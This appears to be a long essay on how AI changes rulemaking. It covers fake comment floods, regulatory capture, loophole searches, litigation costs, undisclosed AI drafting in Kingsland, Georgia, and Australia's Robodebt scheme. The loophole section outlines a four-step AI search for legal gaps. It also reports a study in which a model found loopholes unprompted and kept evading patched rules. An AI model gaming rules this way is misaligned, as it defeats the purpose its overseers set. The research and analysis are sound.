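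Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons". Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer a low price for all of them, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, an agency that can't tell good comments from bad ones may discount them all. If it takes only one comment in a hundred seriously, an informed party's expected gain from filing falls from $20,000 to $200. That is enough to pay for a $5 comment but not for $4,000 of laboratory tests. Informed parties would keep filing comments but stop doing the research that made them useful.

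The old filter wasn't very good, though, because it selected people who had a lot of money at stake, whether or not they were right. A firm with $20,000 at stake and a misleading study would pay the $5,000, while a repair shop with $3,000 at stake and good evidence would keep quiet.

Suppose there are 200 such small businesses, and all of them file when a comment costs $5. The agency then has 10,240 comments, of which 240 are useful. If software picks out 95% of the useful comments and wrongly picks out 5% of the rest, staff spend 364 hours reading 728 comments, 228 of them useful. The agency does far more reading than before but learns from nearly six times as many informed people.

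This works only if the software can recognise evidence. It can detect that a comment cites emission readings, but it can't determine from the text alone whether anybody took them. Comments that take little effort to produce are therefore likely to do the most damage where an agency has to rely on firms for facts it can't check, such as the costs used to set a price cap.

### Fake crowds

Fake comments on proposed rules are older than generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) reports that telecom companies had hired firms that filed comments in the names of invented and dead people. One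 college student used automated software to file more than seven million comments opposing the repeal.

Those campaigns relied heavily on repeated text, which is easy to spot. AI can word every message differently, which makes it hard to tell what happened, as a recent case in California shows.

In June 2025 the air quality board for Los Angeles and its surroundings voted on rules that would set fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. Staff expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Agenda items usually attract a handful of comments at most, but this one attracted more than 20,000 opposing emails from a single company, CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, according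 to GovTech's reprint of the newspaper's report, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

The agency's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails. That is alarming, but five replies are far too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, so a 4% response rate would account for all the messages. Nobody outside the company knows what the AI did, and the consultant who ran the campaign didn't answer questions about who paid for it.

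The board had other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and the region's top federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge. The margin was only two votes, so the emails could have decided the outcome, but so could the local opposition or the prosecutor's threat.

CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign* (2026) describes a later case, in which members of the San Francisco Bay Area's air board received dozens of emails, purportedly from constituents, demanding economic studies the agency already has to do. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 Californian officials asked prosecutors in March 2026 to investigate both this campaign and the Los Angeles one. ("Astroturf" is slang for a fake grassroots movement.) The Sierra Club supported the Los Angeles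 rules and sent the officials' letter, so it isn't a neutral source. Cohn's *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (2026) reports that the US tax authority is receiving overwhelming numbers of comments on proposed rules, many of them AI-generated.

Faking a large number of commenters can be even easier, and can be done without AI. Until September 2026, a sender who attached a file to a comment on the US government's comment website could enter how many people the comment represented, and the site added whatever number they typed to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, whose total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Newspapers had reported 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grants, but the true figure was about 164,000.

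Federal agencies, though, are legally required to consider the arguments in the comments they receive, but not the number of comments, as Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* They also note that totals above 100,000 are rare. Large numbers of fake messages are more dangerous when the decision-makers answer to voters, as many members of the Los Angeles board do, and treat the number of emails as a measure of public opinion.

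### Objections that need an answer

A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection, so five hundred different technical objections may need five hundred answers. The agency can answer a hundred thousand copies of the same letter with one response, because they all make the same point.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how experienced opponents of a rule already fill the record with studies and objections that they can later use in a lawsuit. Agencies respond by writing long defences of everything they do. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit on fine soot. It had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation.

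Suppose an objection to a rule costs $5,000 to research and write, and an official needs eight hours to answer it. Five hundred objections would cost an opponent $2.5 million and occupy two officials for a year. If AI cuts the cost of an objection to $50, the opponent pays only $25,000. AI can draft the agency's answers too, but someone has to check them, because a wrong answer helps the opponent's lawyers almost as much as no answer. If checking takes two hours per answer, the 500 objections still take up half a year of one official's time.

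At $25,000, smaller organizations can afford this strategy too. A small trade association could use it to block a safety rule, or an environmental group to block a repeal. Detailed rules are the most vulnerable because they have more provisions to object to. If each provision attracts five objections, a rulebook of 10 provisions attracts 50 and one of 100 attracts 500. Detailed rules also need more frequent updates, and each update starts the process again.

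### Can AI expose capture?

Broughel was replying to *AGI's Bureaucratic Future*, an essay in which Caputo argues that government bureaucracy may grow alongside very powerful AI and work better because of it. Caputo describes bureaucracy as the way a society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers at scale, and argues that AI could improve all of these.

Broughel objects that this considers what agencies can do but not what officials want to do. If an agency has already decided to favour an industry, a better AI will help it write a more convincing justification. The agency's published reasons needn't be its real ones, and it makes much of the decision before the public sees anything.

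In a note introducing Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But Caputo thinks AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public can use it to examine what agencies do. In a longer article, Caputo imagines a system that lets congressional staff ask questions about the whole record of a rule, such as which assumptions the agency's cost estimate depends on and how the estimate would change under different ones.

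AI could expose some kinds of regulatory capture. If an agency took its cost estimate from an industry submission and three other submissions contradicted it, an AI could find this in minutes. At present, a legislator's aide might need weeks and would probably not try. Officials who expect such a search also have more reason to address the contradictory figures before publishing the rule.

But AI can search only written records, and industry's greatest advantage in the air pollution study was in informal contacts. A law requiring officials to log meetings and keep early drafts would give the AI more to search. AI also can't make legislators supervise an agency if they don't want to, as Caputo accepts, and the same industry may support some of them.

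### Searching for loopholes

A firm that fails to change a rule can still look for a way around it. A *loophole* lets a firm obey the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. In the battery law from the section on accuracy, a firm had to register each battery model before selling it, unless the firm had fewer than 50 employees. An AI system could search for a way out like this:

1. It splits the rule into the conditions that trigger it, which are that the firm sells batteries and isn't small.
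2. It lists cheap ways to avoid each condition, such as leasing the batteries or replacing employees with contractors.
3. It checks each idea against the rest of the law, which may treat a long lease as a sale.
4. It ranks the ideas that survive by how much they would save, after costs and legal risk.

Many tax shelters work by combining provisions that are sensible on their own. For example, a company might make payments to its foreign parent on an investment that the company's country treats as a loan and the parent's country treats as shares. The company's country lets it deduct the payments as interest, and the parent's country exempts them as dividends, so neither country taxes the money.

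Finding such combinations by hand is slow, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the rulebook. Ten provisions make 45 pairs, while 100 make 4,950. If a lawyer charges $50 to consider each pair, searching the longer rulebook costs $247,500. At 10 cents a pair, an AI could do it for $495. Cheaper analysis therefore helps firms search a long rulebook for gaps as well as follow it.

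Even a fairly weak model can find ways around regulations. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, to pursue targets in simulated settings governed by real past regulations, many of which had well-known loopholes. The model rediscovered about 61% of those loopholes without being told to look for them, and it also found new ones. When the researchers closed a loophole, the model adjusted its scheme to get around the new wording, and repeated patches didn't stop it.

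The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the old loopholes, which would make the 61% less impressive. But that can't easily explain how the model found new loopholes or got around the patches. A simulation can't show whether a real court would accept the schemes, though.

Drafters can run the same search before a law takes effect and fix what they find. They have the advantage of going first, but they have to find nearly every loophole. Suppose their search removes 16 of the 20 loopholes in a bill. If each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of finding each of the remaining four, the firms will almost certainly find all four between them, and advisers can sell them to everyone else.

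The number of open loopholes depends on how fast firms find them and how fast the government closes them. If firms find one a year and the government takes 18 months to close each one, an average of 1.5 are open at any time. If AI helps firms find one a month and the government gets no faster, the average rises to 18. To bring it back to 1.5, the government would have to close each loophole in about six weeks.

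US limits on exporting AI chips to China show how slow the cycle can be. The limits of October 2022 applied to chips above certain thresholds, including one for how fast they exchange data with each other. Nvidia soon designed versions of its chips that fell below that speed. The government changed the thresholds a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new ones. Nvidia didn't need an AI search to do this either, since the thresholds were public.

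Governments can limit avoidance without finding every gap in the rules. Many tax systems have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets courts disregard a scheme whose main purpose is to avoid tax. Despite its name, it is a standard rather than a rule. It makes AI-generated avoidance schemes much less valuable, but it also makes honest firms less certain how unusual transactions will be taxed. Britain also requires promoters to report certain tax schemes, which gives the government a chance to act before many people have used them.

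Firms will probably benefit from AI searches for loopholes before regulators do, because a firm can use a loophole the day it finds it, while a legislature has to vote to close it. An agency has a better chance of keeping up if it can amend its own rules quickly and has a general standard to fall back on.

Avoidance could decide whether detailed rules are worthwhile. In the regulator's example, the long rulebook was better by $11.5 million at $50 a provision. If avoidance cancelled more than 46% of the long rulebook's $25 million reduction in harm and misfit, the short rulebook would be cheaper again. Small firms matter here, since many obey a rule today only because advice on avoiding it would cost more than they would save.

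### One supplier for both sides

A few companies supply the most capable models to both firms and regulators. Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo also warns that suppliers who control the systems used for public participation could gain leverage over the agencies that depend on them.

An AI supplier's leverage over an agency depends on how much it would cost the agency to switch. If retesting its procedures with another company's model would cost the agency $5 million, the supplier can raise its price by almost that much before the agency switches. If the agency has kept its data and tests in a form that works with any model, switching might cost $500,000, and the supplier can raise its price by only a tenth as much. Caputo recommends such portability, along with rights to audit the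 system, staff who can evaluate it and publicly developed AI for core functions.

A company that supplies AI to a regulator may also have an interest in the rules. The US Department of Transportation plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini. The department also regulates vehicle safety, and Google's parent company owns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. There is no sign that Gemini favours Waymo. But if a model consistently described one company's technology slightly more favourably, the bias would be hard to detect from a few drafts, and the department has been losing the experts who might notice it. An agency could at least have another company's model review any draft that affects its AI supplier.

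A regulator who searches a draft rule with the model that firms use will tend to find the loopholes they would find. But if the regulator also checks compliance with that model, and the model misreads a provision, firms will break the rule by mistake and the regulator will miss the violations. The regulator therefore needs the firms' model to look for loopholes and a different one to check compliance.

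### Do the savings survive competition?

Competition, like a growing rulebook, could use up what AI saves. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that this can happen wherever two sides oppose each other. Clients pay for outcomes, such as winning a case, which depend on doing better than the other side. If both sides can write twice as much for the same money, both will, and neither will be closer to winning.

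A standard model of contests, from the economist Gordon Tullock, makes this precise. Suppose a firm and a consumer group disagree about a decision that is worth *V* to each of them, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total hours of work. An hour costs the firm *c* and the group *d*. When neither side can do better by changing its hours, each spends:

*V* × *c* × *d* / (*c* + *d*)²

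The firm's chance of winning is *d* / (*c* + *d*). If the decision is worth $4 million to each side, the results are:

| Cost of an hour to the firm | Cost of an hour to the group | Firm's chance of winning | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | 50% | $1 million |
| $20 | $20 | 50% | $1 million |
| $20 | $200 | 91% | $330,000 |

When AI makes work ten times cheaper for both sides, each side does 50,000 hours' worth of work instead of 5,000 and spends the same amount as before. When only the firm has AI, both sides spend much less because the opposing group can't keep up, and the firm nearly always wins. Lower spending on disputes is therefore a poor sign that AI is working well, because it could mean that one side has given up.

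The model is exaggerated, since the stronger argument sometimes wins with fewer pages, but there is some evidence of the pattern. Computers made it much easier to search documents, which could have lowered the cost of discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant material. But lawyers could also request more documents and overwhelm their opponents with them. At 200 of the largest US companies, average litigation costs in cases with large legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 40% after inflation. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation caused the increase.

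Contracts have also grown longer. The typical US merger agreement went from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. Some scholars think the extra pages deal with real legal risks, while others point out that German contracts seem to do the same job in fewer words.

Much compliance work, such as filing tax returns or checking customers against a sanctions list, involves no opponent, so savings from AI there should last. They are much less secure when firms argue over a penalty, a price cap or the wording of a new rule.

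Limiting the amount of work can preserve the savings. If the regulator in the example accepted only as many pages as each side used to produce in 5,000 hours, each would spend $100,000 instead of $1 million. Courts already often set page limits. Curl and colleagues also suggest that judges make more use of neutral experts, whom both parties pay, so that the two sides don't keep hiring rival specialists. A regulator setting a price cap could do the same.

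### Why cheaper lawsuits may mean more of them

AI could also change how many disputes reach a court. According to *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026), cheaper drafting lets people write more complete contracts, which leave less to argue about, but cheaper litigation makes it less important to avoid disputes. Nobody can say in general which effect is stronger. Like more complete contracts, more detailed rules might prevent some disputes over what the law requires.

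But Thompson expects AI to make a trial more likely once a dispute has begun. Two sides settle when both would rather avoid the cost of a trial, and AI lowers that cost. Thompson's example is a dispute over a used van, but the same reasoning applies to a regulator and a firm.

Suppose a regulator seeks a $1 million penalty. The regulator thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and the firm thinks the chance is 50%. If a trial costs each side $150,000, the regulator will accept any settlement above $550,000, which is the $700,000 it expects to win minus its costs. The firm will pay up to $650,000, which is the $500,000 it expects to lose plus its costs, so they can settle anywhere between those figures. If AI cuts the cost of a trial to $50,000 each, the regulator wants at least $650,000 and the firm will pay at most $550,000, so they go to court.

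The two sides go to trial because they disagree about their odds of winning. AI might reduce that disagreement by predicting what the court will decide. If both sides trusted the same prediction, they would settle even if trials were cheap. But each side's lawyers can also use AI to look for reasons to be confident.

The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold, an estimate that Curl and colleagues describe as very rough but conservative. The courts would struggle with even a twofold increase. Arbel calculates that moving all US funding for civil legal aid to the federal courts would add at most 30% to their capacity. Thompson notes that courts may respond by raising fees or making it harder to bring a case, which would limit the increase but also shut out people with good claims.

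More trials would also change the law faster, because each one gives a court a chance to revise earlier decisions. That could help the law adapt to driverless cars, but investors would find it harder to predict which rules would apply to them, and predictability was one of the main reasons for writing detailed rules.

It would take only fifty extra trials, at a cost of $230,000 each for both sides combined, to cancel out the long rulebook's $11.5 million advantage.

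### Making the contest fairer

To counter fake comments, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana, would require federal agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could publish one sample of each with the number of copies. The Government Accountability Office would study how common computer-generated comments are and what effect they have.

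A check of this kind would stop the crudest floods of automated submissions. If it also confirmed the sender's identity, it would catch people who file in somebody else's name, as may have happened in Los Angeles. It would do nothing about information capture, because a lawyer who submits 500 AI-written objections would pass the check, and the bill wouldn't require the lawyer to reveal who is paying. Officials would learn more from knowing who funded a submission than from knowing that a human sent it.

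Caputo also suggests identity checks and tools that estimate whether AI wrote a text, but doesn't want agencies to exclude comments written with AI's help. That makes sense, because the repair shop with good evidence may need AI to explain it. Detection software is also unreliable, and a comment's style has little to do with whether its evidence is true.

Penalties for false evidence would deal with that problem more directly. Suppose people who submit data have to swear that it is genuine. The agency audits one submission in ten and imposes a $10,000 fine on anyone who invented the data. Inventing data then costs $1,000 on average, more than the $500 that filing is worth to an uninformed party. Honest people pay nothing, so the repair shop can still afford to take part. The fine would have to exceed $200,000 to deter someone with $20,000 at stake, and the agency would need staff who can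 do the audits.

*Public AI tools* would help people who have something useful to say but don't know how to say it. Caputo proposes that agencies offer a system that explains a proposed rule, asks how it would affect the user, and helps turn the reply into a comment with evidence and a preferred alternative. An agency could design such a tool to make its proposal look good, so Caputo would have an independent body review samples of the tool's answers. Large firms would still have better tools, but they could already afford experts, so a free tool may help ordinary people more.

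Even if the tool is free, a customer with $2 at stake has no reason to use it. *Funded consumer advocates* solve that problem because they are paid to represent customers. Many US states have an official advocate who does this when a utility asks to raise its prices, and California makes utilities pay the costs of outside groups that contribute substantially to a regulator's decision.

In the price cap example, knowing the firm's true cost was worth $2 million a year to its million customers. An advocate for them with a budget of $200,000 would cost each customer 20 cents, and would be worth it if it raised the chance of discovering the firm's true cost by more than 10 percentage points. AI would let an office of that size read everything the firm submits. The office would still need the legal power to demand the firm's records, and funding that neither the firm nor its allies in the legislature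 could cut off.

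## Can people still understand and challenge the rules?

To challenge a rule, a consumer advocate has to know what it requires, who chose its contents and how officials apply it. AI makes it easier to find out what a rule requires, but it can obscure where the contents came from and why officials applied the rule as they did.

Three problems can keep people in the dark:

- The rulebook is too long for anyone to grasp.
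- An AI system interprets a rule, and nobody can inspect the grounds for its answer.
- Officials use AI to write or apply a rule without saying so.

AI can help a lot with long rulebooks by explaining them to the people who have to follow them. Undisclosed use of AI is harder to deal with, because people can't question something they don't know about. The greatest danger is probably automated decisions in numbers too large for appeals to handle. In Australia, automated decisions by software that did little more than division produced hundreds of thousands of false debts.

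### Does everyone need to read the law?

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. Among other things, Rex keeps the rules secret, writes a code that nobody can understand and decides cases without regard to it. Fuller argued that a system which fails completely in any of the eight ways isn't a legal system, because nobody has a duty to obey a rule they can't know.

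Hardly anyone reads the law as it is. Taxpayers ask accountants, and builders ask architects. Fuller accepted this, but argued that publishing the rules is worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred studies those of their trade, because other people copy those who know the rules and critics need a text to criticise.

AI could raise that share well above one in a hundred. If a food code has 10,000 provisions and 30 apply to bakeries, a baker needs to understand only those 30. An AI system can list and explain them, citing the section for each, so that the baker can read the sections that matter most. This helps people who could never afford a lawyer.

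Judging a whole law this way is harder, because AI mostly answers the questions a reader thinks to ask. For example, a reader who asks Claude which reports San Francisco's ordinance would abolish might not learn that the city would also audit its surveillance technology less often.

### Grounds that nobody can inspect

The US Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. According to the same summary, Hans van Oostrom, who runs an AI centre at the University of Florida, thinks people generally can't work out how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

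People can judge an AI system's interpretation of the law largely without knowing what happened inside the model. If the system concludes that a battery firm must register because section 3 counts its parent company's employees, anyone can read section 3 and check whether it does. Courts treat human officials in much the same way, judging the reasons they gave and rarely asking what they were really thinking.

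If a model rates a firm's risk at 83 out of 100 and the regulator triples its inspections of the firm, the firm has no text to check the score against. It could still learn something if the regulator ran the same file again with only the firm's name or location changed, to see whether the score changes. That test is easier with software than with an official who remembers the file, but outsiders can do it only if the regulator gives them access.

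Governments also keep simple methods secret. Australia uses a decades-old statistical formula to decide how much help an unemployed person gets with finding work. The formula is a logistic regression, a standard method, so any statistician could examine the formula if the government published it. According to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the formula's basis is secret, there are no data on its accuracy, and people can't appeal the result because the law doesn't count it as a final decision. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the formula.

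### Who wrote this regulation?

When a US agency issues a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act requires a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. These statements have grown very long because courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, as Phillips and Moffa explain in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (2026).

The requirement to answer objections used to guarantee some thought, because officials had to understand an objection before they could write an answer. AI can now write the answer without anyone understanding the objection. A post in Notice & Comment suggests that the Act may therefore be wrong to treat a written answer as a sign of engagement. The post also notes, on the other side, that officials often become attached to a proposal long before the public comments on it. That is a fair point, but having to draft the reply at least gives an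 official a chance to change their mind.

An agency's improper use of AI may also be hard to challenge in court, according to the abstract of a paper by Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Opponents must know which rules AI helped to write, but agencies don't acknowledge using it in specific rules, and AI-written text can pass unnoticed. Courts also apply a *presumption of regularity*, which means they assume that officials did their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. Opponents may therefore need evidence of AI use before a court will help them look for it.

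Agencies were already hiding who wrote their rules before AI. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter examine contractors that write rules for agencies, and warn of conflicts of interest and a gradual loss of the agency's own expertise. Dooling thinks AI removes any remaining basis for assuming that agencies control what they write. Using a chatbot may also leave no record in the agency's files, whereas a contractor sends an invoice.

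Dooling accepts that AI can help with rulemaking but wants people to make the policy decisions. An agency can easily leave one of those decisions to AI by accident. Suppose an official asks AI to draft a rule on battery labels, and the draft exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and gives a plausible reason. If the official reads the draft and approves it, a person has checked the rule, but nobody at the agency chose the number 50. In an earlier post in Notice & Comment, Dooling argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough for significant rules.

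Disclosure wouldn't win many lawsuits by itself. According to another post in Notice & Comment, the use of AI alone is unlikely to persuade a judge to reject a rule, though it may tip a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons. Opponents also don't need disclosure if an agency relies on a study that doesn't exist, because they have a strong case whether a person or a machine invented it. Disclosure would help most with choices like the number 50, where the text looks sound but may not reflect a decision anyone made.

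### The Kingsland transcripts

The fullest record of undisclosed drafting comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that staff had used to help write laws. Some governments refused, many were still searching when the article appeared, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent a complete history of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions.

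In December 2025 Spell had heard that a data centre might be coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. Spell found regulations that another Georgia county had proposed and told ChatGPT to rewrite them for the city. It produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise and its rules on testing generators. Before the council voted in March 2026, one member praised the ordinance as "really good work" but admitted not knowing who had put it together. The council passed it 3–0.

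The ordinance relied on a zoning district that the city reportedly doesn't have (Downing 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*). The city's water superintendent didn't recognise one of its fees and called another a mistake. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins 2026) reports that a landowner then asked to rezone about 700 acres of forest for a technology park, and that the city had not held the public hearing that state law requires. As residents complained, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword a reply so that it wouldn't sound as if the city had broken the law.

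In May the city said it was considering a 90-day suspension of the ordinance, and the city manager apologised, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance.

ChatGPT didn't cause the missed hearing, and residents could object to that without knowing who had written the ordinance. Small cities copied one another's laws long before AI, but AI reduced how much anyone had to read. Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance. But AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) notes that some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda. The city passed one anti-discrimination policy four days after a single prompt, changing only the contact details.

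Nobody told the council that AI had written the texts, and the city has no documented policy on AI. If members had known, they would have had a reason to ask who chose the noise limit, and possibly nobody in Kingsland had. Spell used a free account, which limits access to the most advanced models. A better model might have avoided the wrong fees, but it still couldn't have determined how much noise the residents were willing to accept.

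Other cases have come to light just as haphazardly. Records requests in Everett, Washington, showed that a staff member had uploaded a draft ordinance on tenants' rights to ChatGPT and asked which policy questions the city should consider, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). In Fulton County, Georgia, two commissioners argued over AI-drafted agenda items in September 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026). Wilkins also mentions a member of Congress whose use of Claude on a defence bill became known because some of the chatbot's advice accidentally ended up in the public record.

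### How Robodebt worked

Kingsland could rescind its ordinance before it did much harm. Automated decisions under an existing law can do damage much faster, as they did in Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits that ran from 2015 to 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, investigated the scheme and concluded that it was "neither fair nor legal". The inquiry's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints, explains the method:

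1. The Department of Human Services obtained the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office.
2. Software compared them with what each person had declared while on benefit.
3. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
4. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, which was often the whole year.
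5. If the average was more than the person could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, the department demanded money back. It could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The software divides the year's earnings of $13,000 by 26 and treats the student as having earned $500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the student appears to have been overpaid by $200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The student owes nothing, but the department demands $2,600, or $2,860 with the penalty.

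The legal flaw was just as simple. Australian law bases the benefit on what a person earns each fortnight, and a yearly average can't show that. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014. The proposal sent to the Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and the other later misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

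Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, checking each one and asking employers for details when necessary. The new system sent 20,000 notices a week and left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme had debts based on averaged income.

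The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion of debt. A further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million, according to Carney, who had ruled against the scheme five times in 2017 as a member of the appeals tribunal.

### Why appeals didn't stop it

The notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, so few people could see what was wrong. Those who complained had to go through internal reviews first, and the department often delayed the formal decision they needed in order to appeal. Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 of the false debts reached the tribunal.

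Most people who reached the tribunal succeeded. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* gives the Royal Commission's figures: the tribunal doubted averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. Those figures suggest that nearer one debt in 1,500 reached the tribunal, which is still a tiny share. But the tribunal heard these cases in private and didn't publish its decisions. The department corrected the individual debts and kept using the formula for everyone else. It never appealed, because an appeal would have produced a public ruling.

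The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, received misleading information and reported that the system complied with the law. Ministers then cited that report against their critics for two years. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case. It took a second case, Amato, to get a court declaration that averaged income could not prove a debt.

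### What carries over to markets

Robodebt used arithmetic and dealt with people who had little money. A large bank facing false debts would have hired lawyers at once and probably won much sooner. A small shop's position is closer to the student's. If software wrongly fines the shop $500 and contesting the fine costs $2,000, the owner will pay the fine.

In the earlier example of monitoring software, about half the alarms were false, and the regulator needed two employees to sort through them. A regulator that wanted to save those two salaries could automatically send a fine for each alarm and leave firms to object. About half the fines would then be wrong, but the system would look accurate if few firms appealed.

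A language model would probably not have averaged people's income as Robodebt did, because it can read payslips and treat each fortnight separately. But its own mistakes would be harder to correct in bulk. Robodebt applied the same bad formula to everyone, so one court declaration discredited all the averaged debts. A model might misread one firm's invoice and another firm's contract, and a ruling on the invoice would not help the firm with the contract.

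Opacity was only part of the problem with Robodebt. Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began, and some of them hid it. Publishing the formula would have helped mainly by letting outsiders, who had no savings target to meet, see the flaw too.

### When two AI systems disagree

Suppose the battery firm's largest shareholder owns 45% of its shares and appoints half of its board. The firm's AI concludes that this shareholder doesn't "control" the firm, so the firm counts as small and doesn't have to register. The regulator's AI concludes the opposite.

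Neither answer has legal force. If the dispute goes far enough, a court decides what "controls" means. US courts have interpreted statutes independently since the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in 2024. They still sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) limits this to genuinely ambiguous wording and to the agency's official, considered position. A chatbot's answer that no official has reviewed would probably not qualify.

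Most disputes never reach court. If registration costs $3,000 and a lawsuit costs $150,000, a small firm will register. The regulator's software then determines what the disputed word means for every small firm, although no legislature or court gave it that power.

People can also get into trouble by relying on the government's AI when it is wrong. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* describes a hypothetical resident who asks a city chatbot whether a backyard house needs a permit, gets a wrong answer and builds it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares, but the ruling sets no precedent in the United States.

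American law has been much harder on people who rely on official advice. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurer's local agents told farmers that it would cover their replanted wheat. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Supreme Court held that the farmers could collect nothing because a published regulation, which it expected them to know, excluded replanted wheat. This rule is harsh when the law is too long to read and the government directs people to a chatbot. A fairer rule would not penalize people who gave the chatbot accurate facts and followed its answer, but would still require them to comply once the regulator corrects the mistake.

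### Can code be law?

A legislature can make a calculation binding. US law already does this with the official tax table, which generally overrides the percentage brackets for taxable incomes under $100,000. This works because the table covers every income in its range and anyone can read it.

Making the code legally binding is riskier when the program has many conditions. Suppose the official version of the battery law leaves out the parent company's employees when it counts a firm's staff. If the code is binding, every small subsidiary of a large company is exempt until someone amends it. If the ordinary text is binding, a subsidiary that relied on the program has broken the law. The best compromise is probably to keep the text binding but waive penalties for firms that followed the program, so that courts can correct the code without punishing firms for the regulator's mistake.

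Code can also override the law without any legal status, because it is expensive to change. Carney describes another Australian system, which automatically cancelled unemployment benefits. From April 2022 it no longer matched the legislation, and the tribunal didn't detect the problem. In Britain, the government refused to change the software for Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, after adverse findings about how the software matched earnings to payment periods. It argued successfully that rebuilding the system would cost too much. A regulator that publishes coded rules therefore needs a budget and a deadline for updating them.

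### What each remedy would catch

The table compares what six remedies would probably have done in the two cases.

| Remedy | Kingsland's ordinance | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI or automation | Gives the council a reason to check the draft | Reveals the automation but not the error |
| Logged reasons | Show which standards staff never discussed | Show the invented income in each fortnight |
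| Human appeal | Little use until someone applies the law | Corrects single debts |
| Published test cases | Little use | Expose the formula before launch |
| Length limit | No effect | No effect |
| Expiry date | Forces a review, but late | Forces a review, but late |

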